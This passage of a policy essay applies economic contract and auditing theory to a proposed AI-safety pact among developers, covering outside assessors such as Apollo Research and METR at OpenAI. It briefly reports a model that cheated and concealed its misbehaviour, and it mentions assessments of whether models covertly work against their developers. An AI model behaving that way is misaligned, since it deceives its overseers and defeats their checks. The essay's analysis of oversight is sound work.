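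### Did lower tariffs cause the other barriers?

The trade evidence is better than the evidence from arms treaties because researchers can compare thousands of products instead of a few countries. Niu, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Are Non-Tariff Measures and Tariffs Substitutes?*, studied 4,949 products in 80 economies from 2003 to 2015. They estimated the tariff that would restrict imports as much as each country's other barriers did, then tested whether these barriers rose after a tariff fell. Their method controls for fixed differences between products and countries and for shocks that hit every economy, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

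They found that other barriers generally rose, and rose more for products whose tariffs had fallen by more than average in the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. The rise was small in percentage terms, but the other barriers were much higher than tariffs to begin with, so it was enough to replace most of the lost protection. For instance, cutting a 5% tariff by a tenth lowers it by half a percentage point, and a barrier equivalent to a 25% tariff has to rise by only a fiftieth to make up for that.

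Niu and colleagues used each tariff's level or change from three years earlier, which makes it less likely that the other barriers caused the tariff cuts. However, a government could still cut tariffs on products it already planned to protect in another way. Some new rules also serve a genuine purpose, such as keeping unsafe food or poor-quality goods off the market, and governments would have introduced them whatever happened to tariffs.

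Other studies that Niu and colleagues review found less substitution or none. In Colombia, Goldberg and Pavcnik found that other barriers moved in the same direction as tariffs rather than replacing them. Across 35 countries from 1991 to 2002, Moore and Zanardi found that tariff cuts did not generally make antidumping cases more likely, except in a few developing countries that already relied heavily on such cases. In Turkey, Limão and Tovar found that other barriers made up for only part of the lost protection. Most of these studies covered fewer countries or a single kind of barrier, so substitution could still be common overall, but they rule out a law of constant protection that holds everywhere.

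### Which policies should an agreement bind?

*Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2010) explains why governments might knowingly leave some policies out of a treaty. In its model, an agreement becomes costlier to write and enforce with every policy it covers and every circumstance it allows for, so governments weigh this cost against the harm that each uncovered policy could do.

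In the invented example above, each country would gain 4.5 if the treaty bound the second barrier as well as the tariff. The governments should therefore leave the second barrier out only if writing and enforcing the extra terms would cost each of them more than 4.5.

Horn, Maggi and Staiger study tariffs and domestic subsidies. In their model, the best agreement never binds subsidies while leaving tariffs free, because a tariff is the more direct way to gain at a trading partner's expense. Leaving subsidies free can be sensible if they are a poor substitute for tariffs, or if the country has too little influence over world prices to gain much from using them this way. Subsidies also have legitimate domestic uses that a strict rule might prevent. As trade grows, countries can gain more from misusing subsidies, so the case for binding them gets stronger. This fits the history fairly well,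 since the World Trade Organization's rules on domestic subsidies are stricter than those of the agreement it replaced.

AI developers drafting a pact could apply the same test to each duty they might include. They would ask how easily a company could switch to whatever the pact leaves out, how much harm that would do, and how much work it would take to write and check another term. They could answer the last question with some confidence, but the first two depend on the diversion rate, which nobody has measured for AI safety work.

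### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

These treaties restrained activities that harmed the other parties, whereas a pact requiring evaluations would make developers do something useful, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a unit of the other trade barrier cost the other country 6, twice as much as a unit of tariff. Each unit cut from the tariff would then save that country 3 but add half a unit of the other barrier, which would cost it 3, so no tariff agreement would help. For the same reason, the best reward for evaluations was zero in the original example, where follow-up was worth twice as much as an evaluation. Copeland's reassuring result therefore does not apply to a pact whose unmeasured work is much more valuable than its measured work.

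AI developers' motives are different, though. Governments that gave up tariffs often still wanted to protect their industries, and admirals who could not have battleships still wanted powerful ships, so they looked for other ways to get what they wanted. An AI developer has no similar wish to avoid following up warning signs. It would do less of this work only because evaluations took up the same specialists' time, and if it could hire more specialists, a requirement might displace none of it. A required minimum would therefore probably divert less effort than the treaty cases suggest.

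The treaties are a closer guide to limits on capability work than to rewards for safety work. A company that agreed to limit the size of its training runs would still want a better model, and might look for one through better algorithms or more training after pretraining. Japan's cruiser programme gave other navies a reason to build cruisers, and if one developer found a way round a limit, the others would similarly be under pressure to copy it. Neglect of follow-up spreads less easily, because a company that matches a rival's neglect gains only the staff time it saves.

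Naval rivals could also see what their agreement had missed. A cruiser takes years to build and is hard to hide, so by 1927 diplomats knew which gap they had to close, though closing it took three more years. Signatories to an AI pact would not see specialists abandoning a log file. They would be more like the SALT negotiators, who knew about MIRVs but could not count the warheads inside a missile, and who eventually settled for a counting rule based on what they could see. A comparable rule for AI might treat every warning sign as neglected unless the company could show an evaluator a record of what its staff had done about it, although companies could fill such records with trivial entries.

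The American position in 1972 suggests another difficulty besides substitution. The United States readily accepted a freeze on launchers because it had stopped adding them years before. AI developers will similarly find it easiest to agree on evaluations they already run. Requiring those evaluations would divert little effort, but it would also add little safety work.

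## Can a pact divide the work, or leave a checkable duty unwritten?

Signatories can also try to protect unmeasured safety work without rewarding or requiring any more of the measured kind. They could give the two kinds of work to different people. They could leave a checkable duty out of the written terms, so that one developer can perform or withhold it in response to conduct by another that nobody can prove. Or they could keep secret which parts of the work auditors will examine.

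### Giving each task to one party

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their schoolteacher example to explain why dividing the work helps. If one teacher drilled basic skills and another taught creative thinking at a different time of day, the school could pay the first teacher by test scores without drawing effort away from creative thinking.

Their formal model has two identical workers and many small tasks, all of which the employer measures with some error. An hour is equally tiring on any task, and each additional hour is harder than the last. The employer wants each task to get a certain amount of attention and looks for the cheapest way to achieve this.

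Under Proposition 5, the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. A worker works on a task only if the reward makes up for her last hour of work, so even a small share of a task requires the full rate of reward and exposes her to all the noise in its measure. Suppose two workers share two tasks equally. If each takes one whole task instead, nobody works longer and the employer gets the same work, but each worker bears the risk on one task rather than two.

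Under Proposition 6, if one worker does less in total than the other, she should get the tasks that are hardest to measure. A weaker reward is enough to motivate her, and it passes less of the measurement noise on to her pay.

Suppose six tasks each need one unit of attention. The employer can measure four of them perfectly and the other two only with noise, with rσ² equal to 1 for each noisy task. A worker's cost is half the square of her total attention, so she needs a reward of 3 on each task if she has three tasks, and 4 if she has four.

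| Division of the six tasks | Cost of attention | Burden of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks each, in any grouping | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| One worker has the four easy tasks, the other the two noisy ones | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| One worker has two easy tasks, the other has the rest | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove in Proposition 7 that, when many small tasks differ in how hard they are to measure, giving two identical workers equal workloads is never best. In the cheapest division of the work, one worker does twice as much as the other for rewards twice as strong.

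All the savings in this model come from reducing the risk that workers bear, and risk matters little to a large developer. The argument about the two teachers is more relevant to a pact because it doesn't depend on risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, since a worker may always be able to trade care for speed on the same item. The model also leaves out tasks that make one another easier.

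That omission matters for AI developers. In the original two-task example, the developer does 2.67 units of follow-up without a pact. If outside assessors took over the evaluations, it would do 4 units, and the signatories could pay the assessors well for each evaluation without reducing the developer's follow-up. But if evaluations make follow-up easier, as in the version with complements, handing them over would halve the developer's follow-up, from 8 units to 4. The developer might keep some of that benefit if the assessors gave it their full records. Follow-up would also suffer if the assessors hired the developer's specialists.

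### Separate teams inside a company

A developer could instead divide the work among its own staff, with one team running evaluations and another, on a fixed budget, investigating warning signs. The investigators would gain nothing by switching to evaluations. They would have to work carefully without a bonus for it, as engineers who choose this job probably would.

Under a pact, the company earns the reward, and a manager who runs both the evaluation and investigation teams can move the best investigators to evaluations whenever a payment is due. The signatories therefore need to be able to detect such transfers. They could use payroll records to verify how many people worked on investigations and for how long. The investigators' skill is much harder to verify, and a company could keep the team fully staffed but ignore its findings.

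### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An assessor who works inside a company but for another organisation is harder to divert, because the company's managers can't reassign her. Anthropic pledged to give such assessors the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI's first attempt was a set of agreements with four organisations, announced on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

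| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably the company's monitoring as well | One training run in the first phase |
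| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

According to OpenAI, outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, using their own methods. The new assessors can also examine the training, and some can see source code and monitoring records.

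Each assessor has roughly its own subject, in line with the recommendation in Proposition 5, although Apollo and METR may both examine OpenAI's monitoring. METR's work is also close to the follow-up that outsiders find hard to measure. It will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the chosen run. METR says it accepts no compensation for such work, so it has no financial reason to prefer findings that are easy to count, though developers give it access to models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use.

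Critics doubt that this is the access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

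Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI described the scope of METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that assessors should ideally have the access of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it takes these limits from statements by OpenAI and the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the pledge, which seems fair.

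The restrictions most limit what assessors could learn about follow-up. Training data and saved versions of a model show how the model behaves. But if staff noticed something odd, argued about it and then dropped it, the evidence would mostly be in their messages and conversations.

Apollo may also observe things it can't prove. It can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. So if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

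Four months is at least longer than outsiders have had before. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects to letting companies choose their assessors. Several American proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety work. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would make the largest developers hire one, and a Connecticut law allows a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Developers would typically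 select and pay the organisation that certifies them, so one with high standards could lose customers to one with lower standards.

Supporters reply that private experts understand AI better than government agencies do, and that competition keeps their methods up to date. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it is still much better than letting companies evaluate themselves.

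California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deals with part of the conflict. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verification organisations. An organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but it may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the organisation is free of the company's control, and have a procedure for suspending organisations that, for example, misrepresent facts in their audit reports. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards.

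SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organisation. If somebody sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. The final law rewards passing less, so developers have less reason to seek out a lenient organisation.

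The ban on payment by results gives the assessor something like a teacher's fixed wage. But the company can still decide whether to hire the assessor again. If an assessor earns $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years, a harsh first report puts the remaining four years' fees, $8 million, at risk.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other staff repeat some measurements. Auditors in this group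 reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method alone mattered. Repeating a pollution reading is also far easier than repeating an investigation of a strange log file.

A pact could copy the central pool fairly easily, because its members already have to agree on how to share costs. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run such a fund, with advice from companies and civil society, so that no assessor depended on the company it examined. Its supporters point to the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute initially ran. The administrators would still have to decide who qualifies as an assessor, and developers would lobby them about the choice.

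The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would put an insurer's own money behind its assessment of the risk. An insurer loses money on an accident whether or not anyone had a test for it, so it has a reason to care about follow-up. But it can set premiums only by what it can observe, and a developer seeking a lower premium might concentrate on whatever the insurer counts. Insurers also can't pay for catastrophic losses beyond their capital, so they would have little reason to worry about those losses.

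### Leaving a checkable duty unwritten

Rival developers may know things about one another that no assessor could prove. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) suggests a way to use this knowledge. Bernheim and Whinston argue that contracts are often vague on purpose, not just because of drafting costs or limited foresight. When some duties can't be verified, it can be best to leave other, verifiable duties unwritten too, which they call strategic ambiguity. A party can then perform its unwritten duty as a reward for something that no arbitrator could enforce.

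Suppose Lab A can be candid with Lab B about its safety failures. Candour lowers A's payoff by 2, through embarrassment and staff time, and raises B's by 4, because B can look for the same failures in its own models. B can tell whether A has been candid but can't prove it. B can then share its test data, which raises A's payoff by 5. Sharing also raises B's payoff by 1 if A has been candid, perhaps because A will report back honestly on what the tests found, but lowers it by 1 if A has not. An arbitrator could easily verify whether B shared the data.

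| | A is candid | A is not candid |
|---|---|---|
| B shares its data | A gets 3, B gets 5 | A gets 5, B loses 1 |
| B does not share | A loses 2, B gets 4 | Neither gets anything |

If the pact leaves sharing to B's discretion, B shares only if A has been candid. A gets 3 if it is candid and nothing if it isn't, so it is candid, and the two labs together gain 8. If the pact makes sharing compulsory, A gets the data whatever it does and avoids the burden of candour. A then gets 5 and B loses 1, for a total of 4. Enforcing sharing, which the labs can verify, has removed A's incentive to be candid, which they can't verify.

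This works only because B acts after A, and because candour makes B more willing to share. Discretion fails if any of several things changes:

- If B has to decide before it learns whether A has been candid, A saves the 2, B expects this and refuses to share, and both get nothing.
- If B gains from sharing in any case, perhaps because accidents at A would harm it too, A gets the data without being candid.
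- If sharing always hurts B, because better data helps a rival compete, B never shares and A has no reason to be candid.
- If candour costs A more than 5, for instance because it would invite a lawsuit, A stays silent and B keeps its data.
- If B sometimes misjudges A, its response is a weaker incentive. Suppose B always shares when it believes A has been candid and never otherwise. A then gains from candour only if B judges correctly more than 70% of the time.

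Compulsory sharing would give the labs 4. Leaving sharing to B's discretion would give them 8 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so they should prefer discretion only if they think it more likely than not to work. They could reduce the risk by requiring B to share some of its data regardless. A would still be candid as long as the data left to B's discretion was worth more than 2 to A.

An outside assessor can reward candour in a similar way. When METR (2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it learned, partly from incidents OpenAI shared, that the model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR took it as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's safety practices that the company had detected and disclosed these problems. On a checklist that only tallied incidents, the same disclosure would have counted against OpenAI.

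Repeated dealings can make discretion work where a single exchange would not. In the model in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Sanga 2017), this happens only when the parties are moderately patient. Very patient parties need no contract because they keep their promises for the sake of future dealings, while very impatient ones break even small promises. A developer that believes the race for advanced AI will be over in two years has little reason to protect a relationship beyond that, so it may be too impatient for discretion to work.

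Sanga also tested the idea on real contracts, using a difference between state laws. A noncompete is an employee's promise not to join or start a competing business after leaving, usually for one or two years. California's courts treat these promises as void, while courts in most other states enforce reasonable ones. For a California employer, a noncompete is much like a duty whose breach nobody can prove. If Bernheim and Whinston are right, California employers should respond by leaving one of their own duties unenforceable too.

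Sanga (2018), in *Incomplete Contracts*, found this pattern among large American companies. Outside California, companies paid departing executives their severance at once, with no discretion to withhold it. In California, the same companies paid it in instalments that they could stop if the executive joined a competitor. In the 2017 draft, which covered technology companies, 26% of California contracts still included a noncompete, compared with 85% elsewhere. A California executive who kept a promise not to compete probably couldn't sue for the instalments, because a court might refuse to enforce a payment tied to a void promise. But a court might instead ignore the condition and make the company pay in every case, so the company's discretion is uncertain.

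Sanga studied what companies wrote and did not observe whether executives kept their promises. Employers also must protect their reputation with future recruits, whereas the other members of a pact might not punish a lab for unfairly withholding data if they couldn't see why it had done so. Sanga's companies were also using vagueness to get around the law. AI developers could do the same to keep promises that competition law forbids, such as not to hire one another's researchers, so a government that joined a pact would have good reason to distrust unwritten terms.

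### Keeping the criteria secret

Signatories can also write a duty to pass inspections into the pact but keep secret what the inspectors will examine. Suppose a model could cause trouble in ten areas, proper safety work costs the developer $1 million in each, and auditors can examine only two areas a year. If the auditors announce the two areas, a penalty of $1.5 million for neglecting either makes the developer work on those two and ignore the rest. If they keep the choice secret, each area has a one in five chance of inspection. The average penalty for neglecting an area is then $300,000, less than the $1 million cost of the work, so the developer does no work in any area.

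With a penalty above $5 million, secret inspections lead the developer to work on all ten areas, while announced inspections still protect only two. Secret inspections therefore need strong penalties, and a pact with weak penalties works better if the tests are announced. Lazear (2006) made a similar argument about school exams and police speed checks in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*.

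Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, studied a worker with two measurable tasks who alone knows which is easier for him. If he knows the pay formula, he can concentrate on the easier task. If he knows only that a coin toss will decide which task counts heavily and which lightly, and he dislikes risk, he will divide his effort more evenly so that his pay depends less on the toss. In some settings, hiding the weights this way does better than any transparent scheme they consider, although it makes the worker bear more risk for a given amount of effort. They found secrecy more attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done, when the worker has only a slight preference between them, and when he strongly dislikes risk.

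Risk aversion would not lead a large developer to balance its work this way, so the case for secrecy in a pact depends on the penalties. Secrecy also can't help with work that auditors couldn't judge even if they examined it closely.

Auditors may be able to judge some follow-up by looking at a few cases in depth. They could pick ten of a company's 1,000 strange log files at random and spend several days on each. If the company had dismissed one file in five without proper follow-up, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it had dismissed one in twenty, the chance would be 40%. The company wouldn't know in advance which files to handle carefully. But it could protect itself by recording fewer strange files in the first place, so the list would have to come from automatic monitoring that staff can't edit.

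METR's agreement with OpenAI has some of these features. METR sets its own priorities as it goes, so OpenAI can't prepare for each search, although both sides know which training run METR will examine.

Secret criteria can seem unfair, and they make disputes over a failed audit even harder to settle, because an arbitrator would have to decide whether the inspectors chose the criteria honestly or picked them to fit the result. In a pact among rivals, members may suspect that a competitor influenced the criteria or learned them early. A company that expects inspectors to catch it out may also become less candid with them.

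Signatories could limit these drawbacks as examination boards do, by publishing the areas and standards and keeping secret only which areas will be tested. They could choose the areas by lot and give the result to an arbitrator in a sealed envelope, to be opened after the inspection. But a test is no longer a surprise once inspectors have used it, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

### Combining counts with judgement

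Experts can also judge work that a count leaves out, but signatories may not keep a promise to pay for work the experts rate highly. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies employers who combine a formal bonus that a court will enforce with an informal one based on the employer's own view of the work. These employers pay the informal bonus only because refusing would destroy the worker's trust and the future gains that depend on it.

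Suppose the signatories promise a developer $10 million for each year in which a panel judges its follow-up to be good, and they gain $5 million a year after paying the bonus. If they cheated by pressing the panel to find fault, the developer would stop trusting them, leaving the signatories with the best purely formal contract, which is worth $2 million a year to them. Cheating would save them $10 million once but lose them $3 million a year, which is worth $30 million today at an interest rate of 10%, so they keep their promise.

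Now suppose somebody invents a better way to count evaluations, which raises the value of the formal contract to $4.2 million a year but adds nothing to the arrangement with the panel. If the signatories break their promise, they now lose only $800,000 a year, worth $8 million today, so they would rather break it and save the $10 million. The developer can foresee this and won't rely on the panel. That leaves only the formal contract, and the signatories get $4.2 million a year instead of $5 million. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy prove more generally that a good enough formal measure can make every informal promise impossible to keep.

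They also found that formal and informal bonuses can support each other. In some cases, neither is worth offering alone, but a combination is. If a modest reward for published evaluations provides part of the incentive, the informal bonus can be smaller, which makes it less tempting to withhold. A panel could also use its judgement to correct the count, for instance by treating five trivial evaluations as one.

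Signatories to a pact could also pay the bonus money into a fund in advance and send whatever the panel withholds to public research. They would then save nothing by cheating. A rival might still enjoy seeing a competitor get a bad verdict, which is a reason to choose outsiders for the panel.

Developers would also spend time trying to impress the panel. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that organisations limit lobbying by their own staff partly by restricting communication, and a panel could similarly hear from developers only at set times. Embedded assessors would know enough to serve on the panel, but they would be suitable only if the developer they were judging had no say in whether they could return.
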